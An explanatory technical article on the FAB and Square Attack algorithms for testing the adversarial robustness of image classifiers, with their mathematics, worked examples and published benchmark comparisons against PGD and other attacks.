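# FAB and Square Attack: two tests of adversarial robustness by Matthias Hein, Francesco Croce and Maksym Andriushchenko

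## Why robustness is measured by attacking

FAB and Square Attack are two algorithms for testing how well an image classifier withstands deliberate manipulation of its input. Both take an image that the classifier labels correctly and search for a slightly altered copy that it labels wrongly. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein developed FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which uses the network's gradients to measure how its outputs respond to small changes in each pixel. Square Attack, which Croce and Hein developed with Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, uses only the scores that the network returns. Both belong to AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers use to check claims that a model is robust.

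### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The limit is needed because anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Croce and Hein (2020) define adversarial examples with three conditions in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. Suppose a classifier correctly puts an image x in class c. Another image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier gives its highest score at z to a class other than c, z is no further from x than a threshold ε (epsilon), and z is a legal image, which usually means that every component lies between 0 and 1.

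The distance between an original image and its altered version is usually measured with an l_p-norm. Suppose an image has four pixels and an attack changes them by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0. The l_inf-norm is the largest absolute change, 0.04. The l_2-norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of 0.0009 + 0.0016, which is 0.05. The l_1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.07.

On real images, the three norms can give very different sizes for the same change. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 components per image. Shifting every component by 8/255, a common threshold, produces a change of 0.031 in l_inf, about 1.7 in l_2 and about 96 in l_1. Shifting a single component from 0 to 1 produces a change of 1 in all three norms, which is much smaller than before in l_1 but about 32 times larger in l_inf. The norm therefore determines what an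 attack looks like. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes l_inf changes as small and spread over all features, l_1 changes as sparse, and l_2 changes as in between, spread out but still localized. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify both a norm and a threshold to be meaningful.

Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack whose changes to the input stay within a set threshold. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack breaks 100 of those, its robust accuracy is 80%. If a better attack breaks 850, the same model's robust accuracy is 5%.

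### Why nobody computes the exact answer

Attacks would be unnecessary if we could compute, for every test image, the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. The sizes of these changes would give us the true robust accuracy. The calculation is easy for a linear classifier if we ignore the limits on pixel values, because the distance to a rival class is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. But neural networks are not linear. Many are built from ReLUs, units that leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit has two states, so a network with n of them can have up to 2^n linear cases.

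Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding what outputs a ReLU network can produce is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They started from 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in which we are given a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false literals, and must decide whether some assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause. For each clause they built a small piece of network that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), which is 1 if any of the three literals is 1, and 0 if none is. A last node adds up the n clause outputs, and it can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast method for deciding what outputs a ReLU network can produce would therefore also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

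That theorem concerns general properties of networks. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) adapts it to show that finding the worst change within an l_inf threshold, which is a box of allowed values, is NP-hard. Approximating the answer can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves for the l_1-norm that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the true value for a network of n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

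All of these are worst-case results, and some of the networks that people actually train are easier to verify. But Weng and colleagues noted that Reluplex, an exact method, could need a few hours for a single data point on a network with 300 hidden neurons. The tools have improved enormously since, but there is still a gap between the networks they can verify and the networks people train. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verification an open problem. Their benchmarks include a 138-million-parameter image network, so size alone no longer rules a model out. But the vision transformers they include are cut down to two or three layers and tested at a threshold of 1/255, an eighth of the common CIFAR-10 value. Verifiers must still choose between approximate bounds and much more computation,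 according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

### What an attack can and cannot establish

An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 0.05, the smallest adversarial change is at most 0.05, but it could be 0.01. If the attack finds nothing, that doesn't prove the model is robust. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) warn in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the bound may be arbitrarily loose. A weak attack always makes a model look safer than it is.

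There are also lower bounds on robustness. Hein and Andriushchenko gave the first that hold for an individual input, by dividing the gap between two class scores by the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink anywhere in a ball around the input. No attack can succeed within the resulting radius. For neural networks, they worked out the bound only for those with one hidden layer. Mosbach and colleagues point out that such guarantees are usually too small to be useful unless training is designed to enlarge them, and that such training may interfere with the defence being evaluated. At least in 2018, the robustness of large models therefore had to be measured by attacking them.

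Some attacks test whether any adversarial example exists within a given ε. They fix the threshold, look for the most damaging change inside it, and have to be run again for every new threshold. Others, including FAB, look for the smallest adversarial change, so a single run gives robust accuracy at every threshold. For example, if such an attack fools a classifier on three images with changes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, robust accuracy on those three is two thirds at ε = 0.02, one third at ε = 0.05 and zero at ε = 0.06.

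### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack for a fixed threshold is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and it climbs that loss by changing the image while leaving the network alone. In the l_inf version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular, one step is

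x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old, y)) )

where y is the correct class, L the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α the step size. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the threshold. It computes the gradient and moves every pixel by α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the allowed range back to its edge. Take a pixel with value 0.50, a threshold of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01. Three upward steps bring it to 0.53; a fourth would reach 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. After a set number of steps the run ends. A restart repeats it from another random point, and the attacker keeps the best result. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, is the same thing with a single step of size ε.

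Mądry and colleagues also used PGD as a defence. In adversarial training, PGD alters each training image and the network learns from the altered version, so training minimises the loss on the worst changes PGD can find. Their best models kept an accuracy above 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. They also suggested that PGD was a "universal" adversary among methods that use only gradients, because 100,000 random starts on the same image ended at nearly the same loss, although they granted that isolated peaks of higher loss might exist.

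The evidence came from normally trained and adversarially trained networks, and it did not hold for other kinds of model, partly because of the step size. Steps that are too small leave the attack on the nearest minor peak, and steps that are too large make it jump back and forth across the allowed region. Mosbach and colleagues tested two defences that need little compute and regularise the logits, the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities. They ran PGD on 1,000 MNIST images with the default settings, then with steps about twenty times larger and 200 iterations instead of 40, and then added 10,000 restarts.

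| MNIST model | Default PGD | Larger steps, more iterations | The same with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The figures are robust accuracies, so lower means a stronger attack. The two logit defences had almost no robustness; they had only covered the loss surface with small peaks where PGD got stuck. The adversarially trained model lost seven points and remained robust. PGD also has no single good step size. In the FAB paper, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) searched for the step size that worked best on average and arrived at ε/10 for l_inf, ε/4 for l_2 and ε/2 for l_1.

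### How the loss can go silent

PGD's other weak point is the loss it usually climbs, the **cross-entropy**: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, its gradient works out as

p_wrong · (∇z_wrong − ∇z_right)

where z stands for a logit and p_wrong is the probability of the wrong class. The bracket holds the useful information, the direction in which the wrong class gains on the right one. The factor in front is only a weight.

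If the logits are 3 for the right class and 1 for the wrong one, p_wrong is 1/(1 + e^2), about 0.12, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 leaves the largest logit the largest on every image, so no decision changes and every adversarial example remains. But the gap between the two logits grows from 2 to 200, and p_wrong falls to about e^−200, or roughly 10^−87. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is around 10^−45, so the computer stores zero. (The bracket also grows a hundredfold, but that is far too little to compensate.) The l_inf version of PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can work with very small values, but the sign of zero is zero and the image stays the same. More iterations don't help, and a restart helps only if it lands where the gap is far narrower.

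This happens in published models. The FAB paper examines a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues trained with a new loss. Under PGD on the cross-entropy loss, its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 90.2% with a step size of either ε/10 or ε/2. Croce and Hein then divided the logits by a million, which changes no decision but gives the attack a gradient to follow, and reran the attack. Robust accuracy fell to 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger. Pang and colleagues had reported that cross-entropy was a poor target for their model and had attacked their own loss instead, but that gave 31.4%, still far too high an estimate. FAB avoids the problem by using differences between logits, which keep their direction under any rescaling.

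Vanishing gradients and surfaces full of small peaks are both forms of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. Operations without a usable derivative and random steps inside the network can have the same effect. Masking can also be unintentional. A defender who trains until PGD fails may have produced a robust model or a masked one, and one cannot tell which from the PGD score alone. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recall that a group of defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 turned out, shortly after the acceptance decisions, to depend on masking.

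One way around the problem is to attack without using gradients. PGD and FAB are white-box attacks, meaning that they have full access to the network and can compute its gradients. A black-box attack can only query the model, which means submitting an input and observing the output. If the model returns its class scores as well as its final answer, the attack is score-based. Square Attack uses random trial and error instead of gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect it. This makes it useful even to someone with full access to the network.

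### The order of the work

The group had worked on both robustness guarantees and attacks before it wrote FAB or Square Attack. Hein and Andriushchenko's 2017 paper was mainly about guarantees, but they needed good upper bounds to see how tight their lower bounds were. They therefore devised a fast way to find the smallest change that reaches a linear decision boundary while keeping pixel values within the legal range. FAB uses that calculation at every step. The warning about PGD's settings comes from the group's 2018 study with Marius Mosbach, Thomas Trost and Dietrich Klakow, which Croce and Hein cite in both of their 2020 papers.

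FAB appeared as a preprint in July 2019, and *Square Attack* followed on 29 November. The AutoAttack paper, which combined the two attacks with two improved PGD variants, appeared in March 2020. The FAB and AutoAttack papers were published at the machine learning conference ICML 2020, and *Square Attack* at the computer vision conference ECCV 2020.

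## FAB: finding the smallest change that fools a classifier

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the distance from an image to a rival class. FAB applies that formula to a neural network by treating the network as linear around one point. It solves this simpler problem, moves to the solution, and repeats the process from there with a slightly different linear approximation. Croce and Hein use 100 iterations per run in most of their experiments.

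### One iteration

Let f_c(x) be the logit of the correct class c at image x, and f_l(x) the logit of a wrong class l. The decision boundary between the two classes consists of the images at which these logits are equal. FAB computes the logits and their gradients at the current point x, which at the start is the original image, and replaces the curved boundary with a flat one:

f_l(x) − f_c(x) + ⟨∇f_l(x) − ∇f_c(x), z − x⟩ = 0

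Here z is any point on the flat boundary, and the angle brackets mean that we multiply two lists of numbers component by component and add up the products. FAB does this for every wrong class and picks the class whose flat boundary is nearest. The distance is

d_l = |f_l(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values for l_inf changes, the Euclidean length for l_2, and the largest absolute value for l_1. For example, if the correct class leads by 2 and the absolute gradient differences add up to 50, the l_inf distance is 2 / 50 = 0.04. Moving every component by 0.04, in whichever direction reduces the lead, closes the gap.

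That formula doesn't account for the limits on pixel values, but the next step does. FAB projects the current point onto the chosen boundary, which means finding the closest legal image on it. Hein and Andriushchenko devised this calculation in 2017, and its running time grows no faster than that of sorting the components. In l_inf, for example, all components move by the same amount, each in the direction that brings the point closer to the boundary. Those that reach 0 or 1 stop there, and the rest keep moving until the point reaches the boundary. If no legal image lies on the flat boundary, FAB goes to the pixel box's corner nearest the boundary.

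FAB also projects the original image onto the same flat boundary. Let δ be the move from the current point to its projection, and δ_orig the move from the original to its own. The next point is a mixture of the two:

x_new = clip[ (1 − α)(x + η·δ) + α(x_orig + η·δ_orig) ]

α = min( ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ_orig‖), α_max )

where clip raises components below 0 to 0 and lowers those above 1 to 1. The flat boundary is most accurate near x, so the current point's projection probably lands close to the real boundary, but it takes no account of where the attack began. The original's projection would be the ideal answer if the approximation still held that far away, which it may not. The weight α is therefore small when x is already near the boundary, and it never exceeds α_max, which Croce and Hein set to 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The factor η, 1.05 on the same data, makes the attack overshoot slightly,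 because the real boundary may lie a little beyond the flat one.

In a two-pixel example with changes measured in l_2, the original image is (0.2, 0.2), the current point is (0.7, 0.3), and the flat boundary is the line z1 + z2 = 1.2. The current point projects to (0.8, 0.4), which is 0.141 away. The original projects to (0.6, 0.6), which is 0.566 away. The ratio in the formula for α is 0.141/(0.141 + 0.566) = 0.2, and the cap reduces α to 0.1. With η = 1, the next point is 0.9 × (0.8, 0.4) + 0.1 × (0.6, 0.6) = (0.78, 0.42). Its distance from the original is 0.620, compared with 0.632 without the bias.

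The gain is small, but it accumulates because FAB keeps going after it has fooled the classifier. It stores the adversarial example if it is the closest so far, and then steps back towards the original:

x_new ← (1 − β)·x_orig + β·x_new, with β = 0.9

This usually leaves the point close to the boundary, and the next iteration can cross it nearer the original. If the line in the example is the true boundary and η = 1.05, the attack first crosses it at (0.787, 0.427), 0.629 from the original. It steps back to (0.728, 0.404) and crosses again at (0.752, 0.454), 0.608 from the original. The shortest possible distance is 0.566, and later crossings get closer to it.

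### Final search and restarts

Even the best stored image, x_out, usually lies slightly past the boundary. After the last iteration FAB therefore searches along the straight line from x_out to the original. Let s be the wrong class at x_out and let g = f_s − f_c, which is positive at x_out and negative at x_orig. If g changed linearly along the line, it would reach zero at

x* = x_out − g(x_out) · (x_out − x_orig) / (g(x_out) − g(x_orig))

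Since g is not linear, FAB evaluates the network at the resulting point and replaces the end of the line where g has the same sign with that point. It does this three times.

The paper prints a plus sign between the two terms of the denominator, which must be a mistake, because the algebra requires a minus sign. With g(x_out) = 1 and g(x_orig) = −3, the crossing should be a quarter of the way back to the original, but the printed formula moves the point away from the original. The code that Croce (2019) wrote for AutoAttack leaves out the final search, so it can't be used to check the sign.

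In the paper, each restart begins at a random point whose distance from the original is half the size of the smallest adversarial change found so far, or half a preset threshold if none has been found. Croce's code always uses half the threshold, and it reruns the attack on an image only if no earlier run found an adversarial change within that threshold. This makes a test at a single threshold faster, but the results somewhat less precise at smaller thresholds.

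### What FAB adds to DeepFool

DeepFool, a white-box attack from 2016, already used the linear approximation, projecting the current point onto the nearest flat boundary. But it stops at the first misclassified image and doesn't bias its search toward the original. It also lacks FAB's backward step, final search and restarts.

DeepFool also handles the pixel limits less exactly, because it ignores them when projecting and clips afterwards. For example, the unrestricted l_2 projection of the point (0.9, 0.5) onto the boundary z1 + z2 = 1.8 is (1.1, 0.7). Clipping turns this into (1.0, 0.7), which falls short of the boundary. The exact projection within the limits is (1.0, 0.8).

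Croce and Hein tested the additions on an MNIST model adversarially trained in l_inf. The bias towards the original improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. With the backward step, removing the bias weakened the attack at the same number of restarts. The changes that fooled the model had an average size of 0.508 for DeepFool and 0.326 for FAB. DeepFool is much faster, however, and its designers wanted a quick answer of average quality.

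### Rescaled logits and masked gradients

Multiplying all logits by 100 cannot change FAB's result. The numerator and denominator of the distance formula both grow a hundredfold, so their ratio stays the same. Every term in the equation of the flat boundary also grows a hundredfold, so the same points satisfy it. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the result either, because FAB uses only the differences between them. The scale also cancels in the final search, and the other steps depend on positions and distances.

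The CIFAR-10 model of Pang and colleagues shows how much this can matter. PGD reduced the model's robust accuracy to 2.5%, but only with rescaled logits and the right step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% on the original logits, with no tuning.

Croce and Hein also claim that FAB resists gradient masking in general. Their best evidence comes from the same adversarially trained MNIST model, this time attacked in l_2. At ε = 2, with 100 restarts each, PGD left 57.8% robust accuracy and FAB left 0.2%. A single run of FAB left 15.6%. They argue that FAB does better because it depends on the gradient's direction and not on its length. This can't fully explain the gap, because their l_2 version of PGD also normalises the gradient. The Linear Region Attack, an earlier l_2 method by Croce, Rauber and Hein, also exposed the model's weakness, leaving 3.2%.

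### How FAB compared with its rivals in 2020

The main experiments used three data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes. For each, Croce and Hein attacked a normally trained model and two adversarially trained ones, one for l_inf and one for l_2. They computed robust accuracy at five thresholds per model and norm. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 together that makes 30 cases in each norm, over which the average robust accuracies (in %) were:

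| Norm | FAB, 100 restarts | FAB, 10 restarts | PGD, 100 restarts | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | 45.47 | 46.18 | 46.07 | 58.81 (DeepFool) |
| l_2 | 35.57 | 36.41 | 44.94 | 36.97 (Linear Region Attack) |
| l_1 | 29.46 | 33.26 | 49.51 | 35.79 (EAD) |

FAB has the best average in every norm, but a large part of its lead in l_2 and l_1 comes from the one MNIST model with masked gradients. In the averages Croce and Hein give without that model, FAB's lead over PGD in l_2 falls from 9.4 points to 3.4, and its lead in l_1 over EAD, an attack designed for sparse changes, falls from 6.3 points to 0.5. FAB still leads PGD by 11.8 points in l_1. FAB stands out because it did well in all three norms with the same settings, while the strongest competitor was a different attack each time.

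FAB did worst on that same MNIST model, in the norm the model was trained for. At an l_inf threshold of 0.325, slightly above the 0.3 used in training, FAB with 100 restarts left 81.3% robust accuracy. PGD left 64.7% and DAA, a related fixed-threshold attack, left 64.2%, so relying on FAB alone would have overestimated the model's robust accuracy by at least 17.1 points.

PGD also did better on Restricted ImageNet in two of the three norms. With 10 restarts each, the average robust accuracy was 26.91% for PGD and 27.83% for FAB in l_inf, and 31.75% for PGD and 33.24% for FAB in l_2. The differences were small, but PGD found the lowest robust accuracy in 13 of 15 cases in l_inf and 14 of 15 in l_2. In l_1, with five restarts each, FAB did better, averaging 38.12% to PGD's 40.64%.

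On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 1,209 seconds with 10 restarts and 12,093 with 100. PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds in l_inf or l_2 and 70,110 in l_1, but these times cover five runs, one for each threshold. A single run in l_inf or l_2 took about 6,400 seconds, roughly half of FAB's time with 100 restarts, so FAB is faster in those norms only for someone who wants robust accuracy at several thresholds. Croce and Hein acknowledge that PGD could also save time by skipping images it had already broken at a smaller threshold.

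### The targeted version

A single PGD run took half as long as FAB, even though Croce and Hein had chosen the numbers of iterations so that both attacks would make equally many passes through the network. This is probably because FAB needs a gradient for every class, while PGD needs only the gradient of its loss. That is manageable with ten classes, but a typical ImageNet network has 1,000 classes and takes images with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 components, so the gradients come to about 150 million numbers, or 600 megabytes, per image and iteration.

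The targeted version avoids this by choosing one wrong class t in advance. Each iteration then requires only the gradient of f_t − f_c, and the computation this takes doesn't depend on the number of classes. The target only guides the search, and any wrong answer counts as a success. The first run targets the wrong class with the highest score on the original image, and later runs target the next highest in turn. Croce's code tries nine targets by default.

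Fixing the target often improves the result, so the nearest flat boundary is evidently not always the best one to follow. Croce and Hein report that the targeted version almost always gave a lower robust accuracy than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while the ordinary version was almost always better on MNIST.

### Later minimum-norm attacks

FMN, the Fast Minimum-Norm attack of 2021, searches for the smallest adversarial change, as FAB does, but its steps are more like PGD's. It follows the gradient of a loss and then pulls the point back within a radius of the original. The radius shrinks when the attack succeeds and grows when it fails, so the attack approaches the smallest change that fools the classifier. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, whatever the number of classes. FMN also works for the l_0 norm, which counts the changed components.

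Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared FAB, FMN and some twenty other gradient-based attacks under equal conditions, allowing each 2,000 passes per image. They drew the curve of robust accuracy against the threshold for every attack, and compared it with the curve of an ideal attack that takes the smallest change any of them found for each image. A score of 100 means that an attack matched the ideal everywhere. In l_inf, the scores on their five CIFAR-10 models were:

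| CIFAR-10 model | FAB | FMN | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.7 | 97.0 | 99.5 |
| Certified defence | 96.6 | 80.0 | 97.8 |
| Adversarial training, confidence-calibrated | 98.4 | 95.1 | 99.0 |
| Adversarial training, extra generated data | 98.4 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| k-winners-take-all | 0.6 | 81.1 | 95.8 |

The best attack in each row is a form of APGD, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack. FAB is close behind on the first four models, where its average of 97.8 would rank third among all attacks. The fifth model lowers FAB's overall average to 78.3, which puts it outside the top five.

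That model's defence keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the input changes. FAB still fooled it on nearly every image, but with changes far larger than necessary. DeepFool scored 0.9, while ordinary PGD reached 81.9. This suggests that the linear approximation caused the problem, because the local slope is a poor guide to the distance to the boundary where the output jumps. FAB uses that estimated distance instead of a tuned step size, and here the estimate seems to have been useless. The claim that FAB resists gradient masking therefore holds for badly scaled logits but not for every kind of masking.

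Again leaving out the fifth model, FAB and FMN each won on two models in l_2, and FMN won on all four in l_1. However, Cinà and colleagues ran only FAB's ordinary version, which used about 1,600 of its 2,000 passes to compute gradients. The targeted version might have done better.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles from seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a minimum-norm version of APGD, but not FAB. Their results still support FAB's original aim of measuring robustness at every threshold. When they varied the l_2 threshold on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

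They also compared their ensembles with AutoAttack, at its usual thresholds, on 13 models not used to build the ensembles. With 12,000 passes per image, the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 in l_2, lowering robust accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and on 10 of 13 in l_1. In l_inf it did so on only five, and AutoAttack's robust accuracy figures were 0.2 points lower on average. Scionis and colleagues did not test FAB separately, so we cannot tell how much it contributes to AutoAttack's remaining advantage.

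## Square Attack: random search using only the model's scores

Square Attack uses a form of random search, a method from 1963 that makes a random change and keeps it only if the result improves. Random search doesn't specify what kind of random change to try, and the main contribution of *Square Attack* is a good way to choose these changes.

### One query at a time

The attack measures progress by the margin, which is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any wrong class:

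L(x) = f_y(x) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x)

The margin is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it errs, and the attack then stops.

The l_inf version of the attack starts by covering the original image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe randomly raises or lowers each colour channel by ε. The attack then places a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, adds either 2ε or −2ε to every pixel in it. It clips the result so that no component lies more than ε from its original value or outside the range from 0 to 1, and queries the model. If the margin is smaller than the best so far, the new image replaces the current one. Otherwise the attack discards it and tries another square.

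The factor of two keeps the square at the limit. Take a pixel with an original value of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.05. The stripes and earlier squares have left it at either 0.45 or 0.55. Adding 0.10 gives 0.55 or 0.65, and clipping turns 0.65 into 0.55, so the pixel ends at its upper limit in both cases. Subtracting 0.10 always takes it to its lower limit. Each step therefore recolours the whole square, whatever was there before. (Very dark and very bright pixels are an exception: a pixel that started at 0.02 can only go down to 0.)

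Successful l_inf attacks usually change nearly every component by the full ε, so Square Attack loses little by trying only two values for each. But this also means that, unlike FAB, it never looks for a small change. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports that Square Attack fooled the model on every image tested from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but with much larger changes than the paper's own method made.

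The squares shrink as the attack proceeds, much as a gradient method reduces its step size. Each square covers a fraction p of the image, which starts at 5% in the l_inf experiments on ImageNet. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. For an image 224 pixels wide, the first squares have a side of √(0.05 × 224²), or about 50 pixels. The side falls to 35 after 10 queries, 25 after 50, 18 after 200, and finally 3 after 8,000. The initial p is the only setting to choose, and it hardly needs tuning. On one ImageNet network, the attack averaged fewer than 140 queries with every initial value tried from 0.0125 to 0.4.

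### The l_2 version

In l_inf, the attack can change one pixel without affecting how much it may change the others. In l_2, the squared changes to all components may add up to at most ε², so an attack that has reached this limit can increase the change in one place only by reducing it elsewhere.

Square Attack therefore picks two random windows of equal size, erases the change in the second and strengthens it in the first. If the windows don't overlap, and the changes in them have lengths a and b in a given colour channel, the first window's new length is

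√(a² + b² + u/c)

where c is the number of channels and u is the part of ε² that went unused when the attack clipped the image to legal pixel values. With lengths of 0.3 and 0.4 and nothing unused, the first window ends up with 0.5 and the second with 0. The squares add up to 0.25 before and after, so the total length stays the same.

In the first window, the attack combines the existing change with a new pattern. The pattern has two halves of opposite sign, each strongest at its centre and weaker towards its edges. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose it because adversarial changes in l_2 tend to concentrate in a few places. The attack starts from a 5 × 5 grid of such patterns.

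### Why squares work

A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. An attack can change such a filter's output most by changing all nine pixels under it. An attack that may change only a fixed number of pixels per step should therefore arrange them so that as many filter positions as possible lie entirely inside the changed area.

A 3 × 3 filter fits inside a rectangle of a × b pixels in (a − 2)(b − 2) positions. With 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square has 16 such positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle has 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle has 10, and a 2 × 18 strip has none. *Square Attack* proves that, for any number of pixels and any filter size, no arrangement has more positions than a square or the shape closest to one.

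This argument makes squares plausible but doesn't prove they are the best choice. It concerns only the first layer, and it maximises an upper bound on the filter's response. A square of uniform colour reaches that bound only if all the filter's weights have the same sign.

Another reason to use one sign throughout the square is that neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. If the gradient is 1 everywhere in a block of h × h pixels, changing every pixel by 2ε in the same direction changes the loss by 2εh². With random signs, most of the effect cancels, and the loss changes by an amount on the order of 2εh. For a block ten pixels wide, the uniform change is about ten times as effective.

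Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. Every variant eventually fooled it on all the images, but the number of queries varied widely:

| Shape of change | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per pixel and channel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
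| Square | One per pixel and channel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Keeping the pixels together matters far more than making the shape exactly square. With rectangles of random proportions, some long and thin, the attack needed only 20 more queries on average than with squares.

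### What the convergence theorem covers

*Square Attack* also contains a convergence theorem for random search. For a loss g and T iterations, it states that

min_t E‖∇g(x_t)‖ ≤ (2 / (γ·C̃·√T)) · ( g(x_0) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ²·C·L/2 )

where E denotes an average over the random choices, γ sets the step size, and L limits how fast the gradient can change. The constant C limits the size of the random updates, and C̃ guarantees that they make some progress, on average, in every direction. The right-hand side shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so a long enough search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. The classifier may still be right at that point, so the theorem doesn't promise an adversarial example.

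It also doesn't cover the attack as used, because uniform squares make no progress in some directions. The example in the paper's appendix uses a 2 × 2 square and a direction whose entry in row k and column l is (−1)^(kl). This example is wrong, because the entries should add up to zero over any such square, but in the first two rows and columns they are −1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 2. The appendix's conclusion is still right, because a checkerboard, (−1)^(k+l), has entries 1, −1, −1 and 1 there, and they cancel wherever the square lies.

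The theorem's condition does hold for the variant that draws a separate sign for every pixel, which needed 153 queries in the table above. Even then, the theorem assumes a smooth loss, no clipping, and steps that shrink as the run gets longer, so the evidence for the actual attack is experimental.

### Results in 2020

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images, three normally trained networks, an l_inf threshold of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The closest competitor was SignHunter, an attack by Abdullah Al-Dujaili and Una-May O'Reilly. Like Square Attack, it moves every component to one of its two limits, but it works through fixed sections of the image instead of random squares.

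| Network | Square Attack: average queries | Median | Failures | SignHunter: average queries | Median | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% | 471 | 95 | 1.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% | 129 | 39 | 0.1% |
| VGG-16 | 31 | 1 | 0.0% | 95 | 43 | 0.3% |

The query counts include only successful attacks. The median of 1 on VGG-16 means the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of those images. Changes of this size are visible. At 4/255, a change too small for people to see, the attack still failed on only 0.3% of images for ResNet-50 and 5.4% for Inception v3, but the average number of queries rose to 652 and 1,013.

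In l_2, with a threshold of 5, Square Attack failed on 7.1%, 0.7% and 0.8% of images for the same three networks. The best competitor on each failed on 9.8%, 6.8% and 7.9%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared Square Attack with white-box attacks. The next table sets its robust accuracies beside the best white-box results that they cite or obtained themselves:

| Model | Norm and threshold | White-box attack | Square Attack |
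|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TRADES | l_inf, 0.3 | 93.33% (FAB) | 92.58% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | l_inf, 0.3 | 88.13% | 88.25% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | l_2, 2 | 59.8% (PGD, 100 restarts) | 16.7% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | l_inf, 0.3 | 5.0% (PGD, 10,000 restarts) | 2.6% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | l_inf, 0.3 | 4.1% (PGD, 10,000 restarts) | 6.1% |
| ImageNet, post-averaging | l_inf, 8/255 | 76.1% (PGD) | 0.4% |

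TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. The gain there was small and took 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each. The larger differences came from models with masked gradients. On the adversarially trained MNIST model in l_2, a single run of either Square Attack or FAB was enough to expose the weakness, with FAB reducing accuracy to 15.6%. On the two logit defences, one Square Attack run of at most 20,000 queries did about as well as PGD with up to two million gradient steps.

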